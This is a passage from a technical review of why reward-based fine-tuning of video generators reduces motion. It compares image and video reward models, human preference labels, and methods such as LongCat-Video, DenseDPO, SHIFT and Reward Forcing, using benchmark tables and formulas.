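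The developers think that caption length explains the smaller gains in total score on OpenVid and VidGen. HPSv2.1 and CLIP can process at most 77 tokens, and InternVideo2 only 40, or about 30 English words. They therefore applied the rewards only to the WebVid half of their final training set. Compared with applying them to both halves, this raised VBench's combined score for match to the text from 74.5 to 78.3 but lowered dynamic degree from 69.2 to 61.4.

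The limit is a particular problem for prompts that describe a sequence of events, because these tend to be long. If a caption takes 35 words to describe a candle burning down and mentions only at the end that it goes out, InternVideo2 may never receive the ending. The video-text encoder could compare frames, but it was less able than the image reward to handle long prompts.

### A reward for unfinished clips

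In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared a video reward with PickScore on a much larger generator, Wan2.1-T2V-14B. They built the reward from the first eight layers of a Wan2.1 video generator. Because those layers learned to process noisy latents, the reward can score a clip at any point in denoising without decoding it into pixels.

Professional annotators rated generated clips of people on physical plausibility and bodily deformity. Mi and colleagues kept the clips that were acceptable on both counts or unacceptable on both, and trained the reward to tell the two groups apart. They then fine-tuned the generator by alternating between ordinary training on real videos and updates from the reward. For each reward update, the generator denoised a clip to a randomly chosen noise level, and the reward's gradient passed back through the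 last denoising step.

The PickScore baseline also alternated between reward training and training on real videos, but it decoded and scored only the first frame. Another baseline multiplied each real video's training loss by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is VideoReward's motion score, so a video with a score of 1 counted 2.7 times as much as one with a score of 0. The portrait test used 100 prompts from the same collection as the reward's training data. VBench-2.0's human anatomy score measures how many frames show people without visible deformities.

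| Training | Dynamic degree, portraits | Dynamic degree, VBench | Subject consistency, portraits | Subject consistency, VBench | Human anatomy, VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 68.1 | 97.3 | 92.7 | 74.4 |
| Real videos only | 44.0 | 62.5 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Real videos weighted by VideoReward | 60.0 | 65.3 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 79.7 |
| PickScore on the first frame | 38.0 | 62.5 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 84.9 |
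| Latent reward, late steps only | 44.0 | 58.3 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 84.1 |
| Latent reward, all steps | 68.0 | 76.4 | 96.3 | 94.2 | 89.8 |

The full method beat the PickScore baseline on every measure in the table. Thirty raters also preferred its clips to those from each of the three baselines, in 2,250 comparisons of overall quality across 25 prompts. This is quite strong evidence for recommending the full method in practice.

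The paper is weaker as a comparison of image and video rewards. Training on real videos without any reward raised the human anatomy score by ten points, and adding PickScore changed it by only 0.1. So most of the PickScore version's anatomy improvement over the original generator probably came from the real videos. Adding PickScore mainly affected subject consistency, which fell by about four points on the portraits. A reward that changes the first frame more than the others would directly lower this score, and the first frame came out badly in one of the paper's examples.

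The most informative comparison restricts the latent reward to late steps, the last 14 of 40. The same reward, with the same training data and access to all the frames, lost its advantage over PickScore in human anatomy. On dynamic degree, it led by six points on the portraits and trailed by four on VBench. It kept only its lead in subject consistency. Most of the full method's advantage therefore depended on applying the reward at earlier steps, where PickScore can't be used because it needs a nearly finished picture.

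The two methods differ in several other ways:

| | PickScore baseline | Latent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | Choices between still images | Ratings of physical plausibility and deformity in about 23,500 generated portrait clips |
| What they concern | Overall appeal and match to the prompt | Natural motion and intact bodies |
| Frames scored | 1 of 81 | All 81 |
| Input to the reward | A decoded picture | A noisy latent |
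| Denoising steps trained | Late | All |
| Source of the training images or clips | Image generators | A Wan2.1 video generator |

Only one frame was scored because decoding all 81 exceeded the graphics card's memory. Scoring four random frames, as in InstructVideo, would have been closer to how developers normally apply an image reward.

The last row of the table may matter a good deal. A latent reward trained on Wan2.1 clips classified clips from Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo correctly 74.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for one trained on clips from those two generators. The latent reward in the main experiment had the advantage of being trained on clips much like the ones it later scored. VideoReward, which was trained on other generators' clips, did less well in the baseline that used it. Weighting the real videos by its motion score increased dynamic degree compared with unweighted training,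 but lowered the human anatomy score by five points. VideoReward never scored the generator's own clips in that baseline, so the weaker result may be due more to the weighting method than to VideoReward.

A latent reward doesn't have to be trained on video preferences. Researchers have already used image diffusion models as rewards for noisy latents when training image generators. Such a model, trained on choices between still images, could score the frames of an unfinished clip, so an image reward could be used at the early steps too. Comparing it with the latent video reward would then show how much the video judgements contribute.

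## Why do video-trained rewards sometimes reduce motion too?

Rewards trained on whole videos can also reduce motion, so training on still images does not fully explain the loss. Two teams fine-tuned generators on VideoReward's scores, and their videos lost motion, in one case almost all of it. This happened even though VideoReward receives several frames together and scores motion quality separately, and its annotators marked down nearly still scenes.

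### Two dynamic clips out of 72

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, fine-tuned Wan2.1-1.3B. Like many recent generators, it learns to predict a velocity, the difference between the noise and the clean clip, from a mixture of the two. Their method applies the reward to that prediction:

1. The generator makes eight clips for each of 32 prompts.
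2. The reward scores them. Subtracting the average for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch gives each clip a weight $w$, which can be negative.
3. The method mixes each clip $x_0$ with fresh noise $\epsilon$ and trains the generator on the loss

$$w\,\|v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)\|^2+\beta\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the generator's predicted velocity and $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's prediction. A positive weight makes the generator more likely to produce that clip, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The second term penalises departures from the reference model, but the team set $\beta$ to zero by default, so nothing in the loss offsets a slight advantage for still clips.

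The team also generated clips without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens a prompt's influence by comparing the generator's predictions with and without the prompt. These clips should therefore be compared with clips from the original generator, also made without guidance. The test used one clip per prompt, so dynamic degree corresponds to a count out of 72 clips.

| Rewards used in training | Dynamic degree | Dynamic clips | VBench total |
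|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.17 | 39 | 76.02 |
| VideoReward's scores for text match, motion quality and visual quality | 2.78 | 2 | 71.04 |
| The same, with HPSv3 in place of visual quality | 5.56 | 4 | 80.39 |
| The same, with HPSv3 and an optical-flow reward | 75.00 | 54 | 84.13 |

Replacing a video-trained score for visual quality with an image-trained one raised the VBench total by nine points, but motion stayed near zero. The version that used only VideoReward did not keep clearly more motion, which suggests that image training did not cause the loss of motion.

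Both mixtures included VideoReward's motion score, so learning from human judgements of motion didn't prevent the collapse either. One reason may be that the motion score covers stability and plausibility as well as the amount of movement. A nearly still dog can't slide over the ground or grow an extra leg, and the higher score for avoiding such errors may outweigh any penalty for stillness. The motion score also doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't be lower for a still clip of a galloping horse than for a still clip of a lake on the grounds that the prompt called for movement, although the text score could.

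### A reward for fast pixels

The optical-flow reward uses RAFT, the network behind VBench's dynamic degree, on eight pairs of neighbouring frames. For pair $k$, let $m_k$ be the average displacement of the fastest 5% of pixels. The reward is

$$R_{\text{flow}}=\frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\!\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\right)$$

where the threshold $\tau$ depends on resolution. For these clips, 480 pixels high and 832 wide, it is 11.25 pixels per frame. At 15 frames per second, an object at the threshold crosses about a fifth of the picture's width each second. Faster movement earns nothing more.

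A still clip scores 0 and a fast one scores 1. The reward has a weight of 0.7, so that difference counts as much as 0.7 points of VideoReward's motion quality or 0.47 points of its text match. A generator can therefore keep producing motion even if the motion lowers its other scores somewhat.

The gain in dynamic degree is nearly automatic, because the reward and the measure use the same network and threshold, and both focus on the fastest 5% of pixels. The gain still shows that training hadn't made motion incompatible with high scores. But the evaluation relied on automatic scores, so we can't tell from it whether the motion looked natural. The reward also counts camera movement, unlike Pu and Kong's motion term.

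Choi and colleagues don't give the separate VBench scores for the versions without the flow reward, but the totals give a rough idea of how much the reward lowered the other scores. Dynamic degree makes up about 6% of the VBench total, so raising it from 5.56 to 75.00 adds about 4.3 points. The total rose by only 3.7, so the other 15 measures together lowered it by about half a point, which is small and could be chance. The clearest drop is in the flicker score, which was 98.95 for the unguided base model, 99.54 for the guided one and 97.25 for the final version. Some of that drop probably reflects the extra movement.

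For SkyReels, an image-to-video generator, the team changed the flow reward by subtracting the median displacement, which removes most camera movement, and by no longer rewarding ever-faster motion. The reward rises from 0 at a displacement of 3 pixels to 1 at 5 pixels, then falls back to 0 at 8. Even so, dynamic degree was 49.19 when they trained at SkyReels's full resolution with a lower weight on motion quality. That is higher than the guided base model's 38.62 but lower than the unguided base model's 54.10.

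### Criteria that depend on the prompt

Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, found a smaller drop in motion when they trained the much larger Wan2.1-14B with VideoReward. They used GRPO with a penalty for diverging from the base model, and also trained with an existing reward, UnifiedReward-Think, and their own UnifiedReward-Flex.

| Reward | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency | Aesthetic quality |
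|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 98.5 | 96.6 | 62.4 |
| VideoReward | 41.6 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 58.3 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 63.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 70.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 | 65.1 |

Assuming VBench's usual 360 clips, VideoReward reduced the number of dynamic clips by about 61 and UnifiedReward-Think by just one, so only VideoReward clearly reduced motion. UnifiedReward-Flex increased the number by about 44, and smoothness and consistency also rose.

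UnifiedReward-Flex is a vision-language model that compares two clips and writes out its reasons. It always compares them on match to the text, visual quality and camera work, with criteria under each heading that depend on the prompt. It can also add a heading, as it did for action and physics in a scene full of physical contact. It names a winner under each heading, then an overall winner.

During generator training, the model compares every pair among six clips for a prompt. A clip's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so a clip that beats four of the other five scores 0.8. The calculation produces one advantage from the average win rate under the three fixed headings and another from the overall win rate:

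$$\hat A=0.7\,\hat A_{\text{headings}}+0.3\,\hat A_{\text{overall}}$$

The criteria can include how vigorously the characters fight, so a still clip of a fight can lose for its lack of motion. VideoReward's motion score doesn't penalize stillness in this way. But the added heading may not have raised dynamic degree. It affects only the overall win rate, and when Wang and colleagues left out that win rate, the VBench total fell only from 83.08 to 82.89. They don't report dynamic degree for that version. The prompt-specific criteria under the fixed headings may matter more.

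UnifiedReward-Think is the closest comparison, because UnifiedReward-Flex started from a version of it. UnifiedReward-Think applies a fixed list of criteria, and it left motion almost unchanged. UnifiedReward-Flex was also trained further on examples of reasoning from GPT-5.2, and it predicts human choices more accurately (82.5% on GenAI-Bench, compared with 80.3% for UnifiedReward-Think and 73.1% for VideoReward). This higher overall accuracy could explain part of the difference in motion.

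Half of the 90,000 comparisons in the first stage of that further training were between still images. So a reward trained partly on images increased motion, while one trained only on videos reduced it. The benefit may not extend to every generator. UnifiedReward-Flex raised the dynamic degree of Wan2.2, which was already 80.0, by only half a point.

### Motion loss from human labels alone

Reward models learn the patterns in the human choices they are trained on. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, argue that annotators tend to choose clips with little motion because those clips have fewer visible faults. Generators are more reliable on slow scenes than on fast ones, so a typical pair may show a nearly still dancer with no obvious faults and an energetic one with a distorted arm.

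Annotators can favor calm clips without preferring less motion, because lively clips may have more visible faults. Suppose 20% of calm clips and 60% of lively clips have a visible fault. Annotators compare one of each and choose the clip without a fault, or choose at random if both or neither have one. The calm clip is the only one without a fault in 48% of pairs, and the lively clip in 8%. Annotators split the remaining 44% evenly, so the calm clip wins 70% of the time. A model that learns from these choices could use calmness as a proxy for quality.

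Wu and colleagues tested the effect without a reward model. They made two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts, starting each clip from independent noise, and asked people which was better. They removed ties and used DPO to train their generator on the remaining pairs, about 10,000 in all. Motion still fell, so motion loss can occur without a faulty reward model.

They then changed how they made the pairs. They took a real video $x$ and mixed it with two different samples of noise:

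$$x^A=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^A,\qquad x^B=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^B$$

with $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, and had the generator denoise both mixtures. As in InstructVideo, the real video set most of the motion. The two clips therefore moved in nearly the same way but differed in details such as hands and texture. Annotators couldn't favour the calmer clip when neither was much calmer.

These pairs were less varied, and training on them improved visual quality and text match less. To get more from each pair, the team asked for a separate judgement on every second of video. This matters because over 60% of pairs had seconds in which one clip was better and seconds in which the other was. Suppose clip A is better for three seconds, then the dancer's arm bends the wrong way. A single vote for A trains the generator towards the bad arm too. With a label $l_f$ for each second $f$, equal to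 1 if A is better and −1 if B is, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\sum_f l_f\,(s^A_f-s^B_f)\Big)$$

where $s_f$ is the change in denoising error on that second relative to the reference model. Each second now pulls in its own direction. The team used only 10,000 pairs for this version, a third as many as annotators had compared for the other two.

The next table shows results on MotionBench (419 prompts about people in action) and VideoJAM-bench (128 prompts with difficult motion). The values in the last two columns come from VisionReward.

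| Pairs used in training | Dynamic degree, MotionBench | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Visual quality, VideoJAM-bench | Text match, VideoJAM-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 84.16 | 0.192 | 0.770 |
| Independent clips | 72.55 | 80.25 | 0.371 | 0.867 |
| Clips with matched motion | 79.95 | 84.69 | 0.341 | 0.843 |
| Matched motion, labels for each second | 84.73 | 85.38 | 0.376 | 0.863 |

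Using independent pairs lowered dynamic degree on MotionBench by 11 points. Matching the motion recovered about two thirds of that loss, and labelling each second recovered the rest. Quality improved as much as with independent pairs, so weaker training alone doesn't explain the better motion result. In a human comparison on VideoJAM-bench prompts, the final version was also clearly ahead of the independent-pair version on the amount of motion and about level on other qualities.

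Matching the motion may also have put more movement in the training set, because the clips came from real videos that the team had selected for meaningful movement. Ordinary fine-tuning on those videos barely changed dynamic degree, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The missing evidence is a count of how often annotators chose the calmer clip. Measuring optical flow in the 10,000 independent pairs would provide it. Comparing only pairs whose clips had a similar number of faults would then show whether annotators preferred calmness itself.

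The matched pairs are also an unusually hard test for reward models because both clips come from the same generator and move alike. On whole clips, VideoReward agreed with the human choice in 59.7% of cases, VisionReward in 62.1% and VideoScore in 51.2%. On one-second segments, agreement was 71.9% for VideoReward and 72.5% for VisionReward.

The generator's dynamic score fell from 0.680 to 0.652 after training on matched pairs labelled by people, and to 0.622 when VisionReward labelled the pairs instead. VisionReward also measured the dynamic score. The two versions used different numbers of pairs, but the result suggests that a reward model can favour calm clips more than people do, even when the differences in motion are small.

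### A correlation between motion and quality

In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in a reward model. They trained a vision-language model on 121,100 videos with human labels for separate aspects. The model's scores for object and camera motion correlated negatively with its scores for visual quality. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient in the text.

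This measurement is hard to interpret because both sets of scores came from the reward model. The correlation could mean that clips with more motion contain more faults, that annotators marked those clips down too heavily, or that the model learned a bias of its own. Human scores for faults and motion on the same clips would help distinguish these possibilities.

To correct for the relationship, the team changed the weights in DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the winner's motion score minus the loser's, with object and camera motion added together. The winner's weight is

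$$w_{\text{win}}=0.5+\sigma(\Delta)$$

and the loser's is $2-w_{\text{win}}$. If the clips move equally, both weights are 1. If the winner is one point calmer, its weight is 0.77 and the loser's is 1.23. The generator then learns less from imitating the calm winner, which is the intended effect, but it also learns more from avoiding the lively loser. If the lively clip wins instead, its weight is again 1.23. The formula always gives more weight to the livelier clip, whether as an example to follow or to avoid, so it isn't obvious from the algebra why motion should increase.

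In the experiments it did. These versions of VideoCrafter2 include one that used the earlier method VideoDPO, which chose winners with a combination of automatic quality measures:

| Training | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.50 | 97.73 | 96.85 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 | 92.18 | 95.69 |
| Correction for camera motion only | 38.65 | 95.33 | 96.79 |
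| Correction for object motion only | 40.57 | 96.07 | 96.04 |
| Correction for both | 43.26 | 97.88 | 97.24 |

VideoDPO reduced smoothness along with motion, so the remaining movement was probably worse. The full correction returned both measures to about their original levels. But Yang and colleagues also used their own reward model to choose the winners, and the table has no version that combines those labels with ordinary DPO, so some of the improvement over VideoDPO may come from the labels. The difference between correcting one kind of motion and correcting both is better evidence for the weights, because those versions use the same labels.

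### Weighing three explanations

Three explanations for motion loss fit at least some of these results.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward lacks information about time | Image rewards reduce motion, and judgements of whole videos preserve it | Motion fell under ImageReward | Motion also fell under VideoReward and under direct human labels |
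| People's choices confuse calmness with quality | Human labels reduce motion unless both clips in a pair move alike | DenseDPO's matched pairs preserved most of the motion | VideoReward's annotators marked down nearly still scenes, yet training on its scores almost eliminated motion |
| Training raises the score by the easiest route | The effect of one reward varies with the generator and the training method | The same rewards had opposite effects on SkyReels | Motion fell in DenseDPO, which had no reward model to exploit |

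Missing information about time is the weakest of the three explanations as a general cause, because annotators watch the whole clip and training on their choices still reduced motion. It explains why a per-frame reward can't prevent the loss of motion, since repeating a good frame can score as well as a moving clip. Video rewards that sample few frames may have a milder form of this problem, but sampling more frames wouldn't fix labels that favour calm clips.

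DenseDPO is the best evidence for confounded choices, because the same kind of human judgement had a different effect once the clips had similar motion. The experiment also separates this explanation from reward exploitation. DPO trained on a fixed set of clips, so training could not seek out new clips that scored higher than they deserved. If faults in a reward model were the only problem, DPO should not have reduced motion.

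The SkyReels experiments show why the training method still matters. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned SkyReels in three ways with the same mixture of rewards, including the flow reward. Their own method, DiffusionNFT and RAM all adjust the generator's velocity, but they keep it near a reference in different ways.

| Training | Dynamic degree | VideoReward motion quality | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without guidance | 64.63 | 0.06 | 3.18 |
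| DiffusionNFT | 47.56 | 0.61 | 6.43 |
| RAM | 51.22 | 0.49 | 6.57 |
| Velocity matching | 72.36 | 0.41 | 6.03 |

All three methods used the same rewards and raised both preference scores, but two reduced motion and one increased it, so the rewards alone can't explain the difference. The version with the most motion had the lowest motion-quality score of the three, as one would expect if movement makes faults more likely. On Wan2.1, however, the version with the most motion had the highest motion-quality score, so a generator doesn't always have to sacrifice motion quality to produce more motion.

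When training can change the video model itself, slowing motion may be the quickest way to remove faults. The *Golden Anchor* experiment is also consistent with this explanation. In it, VideoReward influenced only the starting pictures, so training had no direct way to slow the video model down. Motion rose in the main version, although it fell slightly in another run that raised the VideoReward score.

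Reducing motion is probably the easiest way to raise the reward because current generators make cleaner clips when little moves. The same tendency confounds people's choices, and training without restraint could turn a modest preference for calm clips in the human data into a large loss of motion. Motion fell by 11 points under human labels in DenseDPO, by 17 under VideoReward with a penalty for departing from the base model, and by 51 under VideoReward without that penalty. These results fit the explanation but are only suggestive, because the generators and test prompts also differed.

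Real footage would allow a cleaner test, because its fast scenes don't have the distorted limbs of generated ones. Researchers could film the same person walking and running, match the clips for sharpness and lighting, and score both with VideoReward using a prompt that fits either. If the walking clips consistently scored higher, the reward would have learned to favour slower motion itself. If the scores were equal but training on VideoReward still reduced motion in the generator's videos, the more likely cause would be that generated videos have fewer faults when they contain less motion.

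## How can an image reward be used without losing motion?

Developers can keep an image reward and protect motion by adding a separate motion reward, or by letting the image reward score only a few frames. LongCat-Video, a 13.6-billion-parameter generator that Meituan released in October 2025, does both. It is also the only main case here in which an image reward caused the loss of motion. SHIFT and Reward Forcing restore motion that generators had lost for other reasons, so they don't show whether a motion reward can outweigh an image reward.

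### Four rewards in LongCat-Video

According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, fine-tuning on HPSv3 alone pushed clips towards stillness. The team therefore used GRPO with four rewards at once:

| Reward | What it scores | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, generic prompt | All frames, averaged, under the prompt "A high-quality image" | Visual quality |
| HPSv3, caption | The best 30% of frames, under the clip's caption | Match to the text |
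| Motion quality | The clip in greyscale | Movement |
| Text match | The clip in colour, with its caption | Match to the text |

The generic prompt removes one penalty on change, because a frame of a dog waiting no longer loses points for failing to show "a dog catches a ball". But every frame still counts towards the average, so if HPSv3 gives lower scores to frames with motion blur, a clip of a running dog can still lose points.

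The team made the motion and text rewards by training VideoReward further on its own human annotations. The motion model gave higher scores to certain colours, so a generator could have raised its score by changing its palette instead of its movement. Removing colour prevents this. The greyscale model also overfitted later than the colour model, as its error on held-out annotations started rising later in training.

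For each prompt, the generator makes four clips. The advantage of clip $i$ is the sum of its advantages under the four rewards:

$$\hat A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\,\frac{R_k(v_i,c)-\mu_k}{\sigma_{\max,k}}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average of reward $k$ over the four clips, and all the weights $w_k$ are 1. Suppose a nearly still clip has advantages of 0.8 and 0.3 under the two HPSv3 rewards, −0.9 for motion and −0.4 for text match. With the HPSv3 rewards alone, its total would be 1.1, and training would favour it. With all four rewards, the total is −0.2, and training moves away from it. If the motion advantage were −0.5 instead, the total would be 0.2, and training would still favour the clip. The image rewards have half the total weight, so the result depends on how heavily the motion model penalises stillness.

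LongCat-Video also keeps GRPO from magnifying trivial differences by using $\sigma_{\max,k}$, the largest standard deviation for a given reward among all the prompts in the batch, as the denominator of the advantage. If one prompt's HPSv3 scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the largest in the batch is 1, that prompt's advantages are a twentieth of their usual size.

The choice of which step to train may also help explain why HPSv3 affected motion so much here. The four clips start from the same noise, and the sampler adds fresh noise at one step chosen at random from the first six of 16. Training then attributes the differences in score to that step. These early steps affect movement far more than the last step, which InstructVideo and most VADER runs trained.

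### How good the evidence is

The team compared single-reward and multi-reward training using example clips and reward curves. Clips from training on HPSv3 alone tended to be static. Adding the motion reward countered this while HPSv3 continued to improve visual quality. The team says the curves from joint training show balanced improvement across the rewards, but they only show that the generator found clips that scored well on all the reward models. The report doesn't tabulate dynamic degree for the two versions, so it's unknown how much motion was lost and then recovered.

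A similar mixture, HPSv3 with VideoReward's motion and text scores, left Wan2.1-1.3B almost motionless in Choi and colleagues' experiment. The outcomes may have differed because LongCat-Video's motion model had extra annotations and greyscale input, because its training used guidance and a small KL penalty, or because the generators differed in size. No experiment separates these possible reasons, so a developer who copies LongCat-Video's rewards can't count on the same outcome.

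Human ratings of the finished model are encouraging but indirect. Annotators compared it with other companies' generators on 500 text prompts, counting both prolonged stillness and excessive jitter as faults in motion quality. They preferred LongCat-Video to Wan2.2 overall, with clear leads on motion quality and text match. In image-to-video, it had the highest rating of four generators for visual quality (3.27 out of 5) and the lowest for motion quality (3.59, compared with 3.80 for the best). A leftover bias from the image rewards could produce that pattern, but so could many other differences between the generators, and the reward stage used only text-to-video prompts.

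### What the best-30% rule overlooks

In a ten-frame clip, the caption reward counts only the three highest-scoring frames. Suppose the prompt is "a dog catches a ball" and the frames of a good clip score 4.0, 4.4, 5.0, 6.2, 7.4, 8.4, 9.0, 8.7, 6.9 and 6.0. These invented scores rise as the dog reaches the ball and fall as it lands.

| Clip | Mean of all ten | Mean of the best three |
|---|---|---|
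| Good clip | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Best frame, held still | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Good clip in reverse | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| The three best frames, then seven of an empty lawn that score 2.0 each | 4.0 | 8.7 |

The best-30% rule reduces the incentive to freeze the video. Holding the best frame gains only 0.3 points under this rule, compared with 2.4 under the ordinary mean. The incentive disappears only if the best three frames have the same score.

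The drawback is that this reward ignores the other seven frames, so the clip that cuts to an empty lawn ties with the good one, although the dog has vanished. The generic-prompt reward may not penalize the cut either, because an empty lawn can be a good picture. It would penalize seven blurred or distorted frames, which is presumably why the team paired the two rewards. The motion and text rewards have to detect that the dog has gone, or that it lands before it jumps.

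LongCat-Video's training clips have 93 frames, so the 30% that count are about 28 frames. At 15 frames per second, they add up to less than two seconds of a six-second clip, and they needn't be consecutive. A different share would shift the trade-off. In the example, freezing gains nothing if only the best frame counts, 0.9 if the best five count, and 2.4 if all ten do. Training the same generator separately with several shares, and measuring both motion and text match, would show whether 30% is a good choice.

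### Scoring only the first frame

The restriction that needs the least computation is to score a single fixed frame. InstructVideo's centre weighting came close to this, and Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the last frame. *ContentV* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator with 8 billion parameters, and according to Mi and colleagues, its reward stage optimises only the first frame.

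The first frame is a convenient choice because of how ContentV compresses video. Its encoder lets each frame depend only on earlier ones, and it stores the first frame separately and the rest in groups of four. A clip of 121 frames becomes 31 latent grids, and the first grid represents only the opening frame. The decoder should therefore be able to produce that frame without processing the other 30.

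A first-frame reward scores only the opening frame, so a video that opens on a dog earns the same score whether the dog then leaps or stands still for five seconds. The score is also unaffected by later frames that blur or drift from the caption, which can lower a reward averaged over all frames.

Rewarding the first frame for matching the caption can still reduce motion. If the caption is "a candle burns down and goes out", the reward may favour a clip that opens on a melted stub, with little left to burn. A generic quality prompt like LongCat-Video's would avoid this, but the reward would no longer favour clips that show the objects the caption names.

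ContentV's results don't isolate the image reward's effect on motion. Its VBench total of 85.14 is for the finished model, and Lin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning and the reward stage together with better visual quality and closer adherence to instructions. Their data selection could also have protected motion. For the later training stages, they kept about a million real clips that ranked in the top 10% for both appearance and motion, with a motion score that weighted the foreground more than the background.

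Mi and colleagues' first-frame PickScore baseline is more informative because they also tested the same training on real videos without the reward. Adding the reward made no clear difference to dynamic degree but lowered subject consistency. Rewarding one frame may therefore preserve motion but let that frame drift away from the others, which reduces coherence.

### Learning what real movement looks like

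*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies image-to-video generators that lose motion during ordinary fine-tuning on real videos. This fine-tuning cut Stable Video Diffusion's dynamic degree from 67 to 33. To counter the loss, *SHIFT* uses two motion rewards that need no human labels.

The short-term reward starts from a simple idea about brightness. When an object moves, the brightness at a fixed point changes because a different part of the object is now there. Whatever change movement can't explain is the residual:

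$$\delta=\frac{\partial I}{\partial t}+u\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}+v\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial y}$$

where $I$ is brightness and $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical speeds that an optical-flow network estimates. Suppose brightness rises by 2 units per pixel towards the right, and the pattern moves right by 3 pixels per frame. A fixed point should then darken by 6 units per frame, and the residual is −6 + 3 × 2 = 0. If flicker makes the point darken by only 1 unit, the residual is 5.

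A still clip also has a residual of zero, and when Ye and colleagues minimised the residual directly, clips became blurry and static. They instead trained a classifier to tell real videos from generated ones using maps of the residual, and used its output as the reward. Real footage has some residual from changing light and camera noise, so a perfectly still clip is no longer ideal under this reward.

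The long-term reward follows randomly chosen points from the first frame through the whole clip. A second classifier receives each point's displacement from frame to frame, its visibility, and the tracker's confidence. Choosing new points each time makes the reward harder to exploit than a fixed grid would.

Training combines generated clips, weighted by their advantage, with ordinary training on real clips. If $\ell(x)$ is the network's squared error in estimating the noise added to clip $x$, the loss for a generated clip $\tilde x$ with advantage $\tilde A$ and a real clip $x$ is

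$$\tilde A\,\ell(\tilde x)+\ell(x)$$

The next table shows what each part contributes on Stable Video Diffusion. VBench motion is the average of the scores for flicker, smoothness and dynamic degree. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how far the statistics of generated clips are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Training | VBench motion | VBench appearance | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
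| None | 85.89 | 83.68 | 395.87 |
| Short-term reward | 91.01 | 81.62 | 502.60 |
| Short-term reward, same noise level for real and generated clips | 87.18 | 82.53 | 472.20 |
| The same, with the long-term reward | 89.31 | 82.48 | 460.00 |
| The same, with classifiers updated during training | 86.98 | 83.63 | 401.76 |

The short-term reward alone gave the best motion average and the worst appearance and FVD, which Ye and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Training on real clips was a better safeguard when real and generated clips had the same noise level. Adding the long-term reward to that version raised dynamic degree from 68.54 to 75.93. Ye and colleagues think that following points over the whole clip stops the generator from producing flickering texture instead of real movement. Judging from the averages, the flicker and smoothness scores together fell by about one point, so the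 extra motion came with slightly more flicker or jerkiness.

The full SHIFT method left appearance almost unchanged in the main comparison, from 83.68 to 83.69, and raised the motion average from 85.89 to 86.70. If flicker and smoothness held steady, that increase corresponds to about 2.4 points of dynamic degree. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised appearance to 85.07, so SHIFT lost nearly all of that gain. The same happened on Wan2.2. This is the main concern for someone using an image reward, since there is little reason to use one if preserving motion cancels the improvement in the frames.

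### Giving lively clips more weight

In *Reward Forcing*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) restored motion in a fast generator that makes long videos in chunks. Zhang and colleagues, who rewarded the last frame with ImageReward, wrote a different paper with a similar title. Lu and colleagues trained their generator to match the output of a slower teacher, Wan2.1. A nearly still clip can look good and already be close to what the teacher makes, so this training does little to correct it.

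They multiply each clip's correction by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is VideoReward's motion score and $\beta$ is 0.5. A clip that scores 1 then counts 7.4 times as much as one that scores 0. A smaller $\beta$ widens the gap.

| $\beta$ | Dynamic degree | Background consistency | Motion smoothness | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 43.75 | 95.85 | 98.91 | 71.42 |
| 1 | 54.68 | 95.14 | 98.31 | 71.73 |
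| 2/3 | 60.93 | 95.02 | 98.46 | 70.61 |
| 1/2 | 64.06 | 95.07 | 98.82 | 70.57 |
| 1/3 | 58.59 | 94.94 | 98.43 | 69.29 |
| 1/5 | 94.53 | 92.40 | 96.40 | 68.26 |

The dynamic-degree figures are consistent with a test of 128 clips. With $\beta$ at 1/2, the number of dynamic clips rose from 56 to 82, which is unlikely to be chance, and the other three scores fell by less than a point. Results for $\beta$ at 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 differ by only a few dynamic clips. At 1/5, a training clip that scores one point higher counts 148 times as much, so a handful of clips may have dominated training. Nearly every test clip was dynamic at this setting, but the other three scores were the worst in the table.

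VideoReward's motion score was also part of the mixtures that nearly froze Wan2.1 in Choi and colleagues' experiments. The outcomes may differ because the methods use the score differently. Reward Forcing uses it only to set the size of every correction, whose direction comes from the teacher, so training can't keep making clips stiller just because stiller clips score higher.

The benefit is clearest on long videos. On one-minute clips, Reward Forcing had a dynamic degree of 66.95, compared with 54.94 for Self Forcing. On five-second clips, the scores were 68.05 and 66.38. Twenty people also rated the one-minute clips on a four-point scale for how rich and natural the motion was. Reward Forcing averaged 3.72, and the next best generator averaged 2.38. These comparisons are between complete systems, and Lu and colleagues also changed how their generator keeps track of earlier frames, so the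 gains can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

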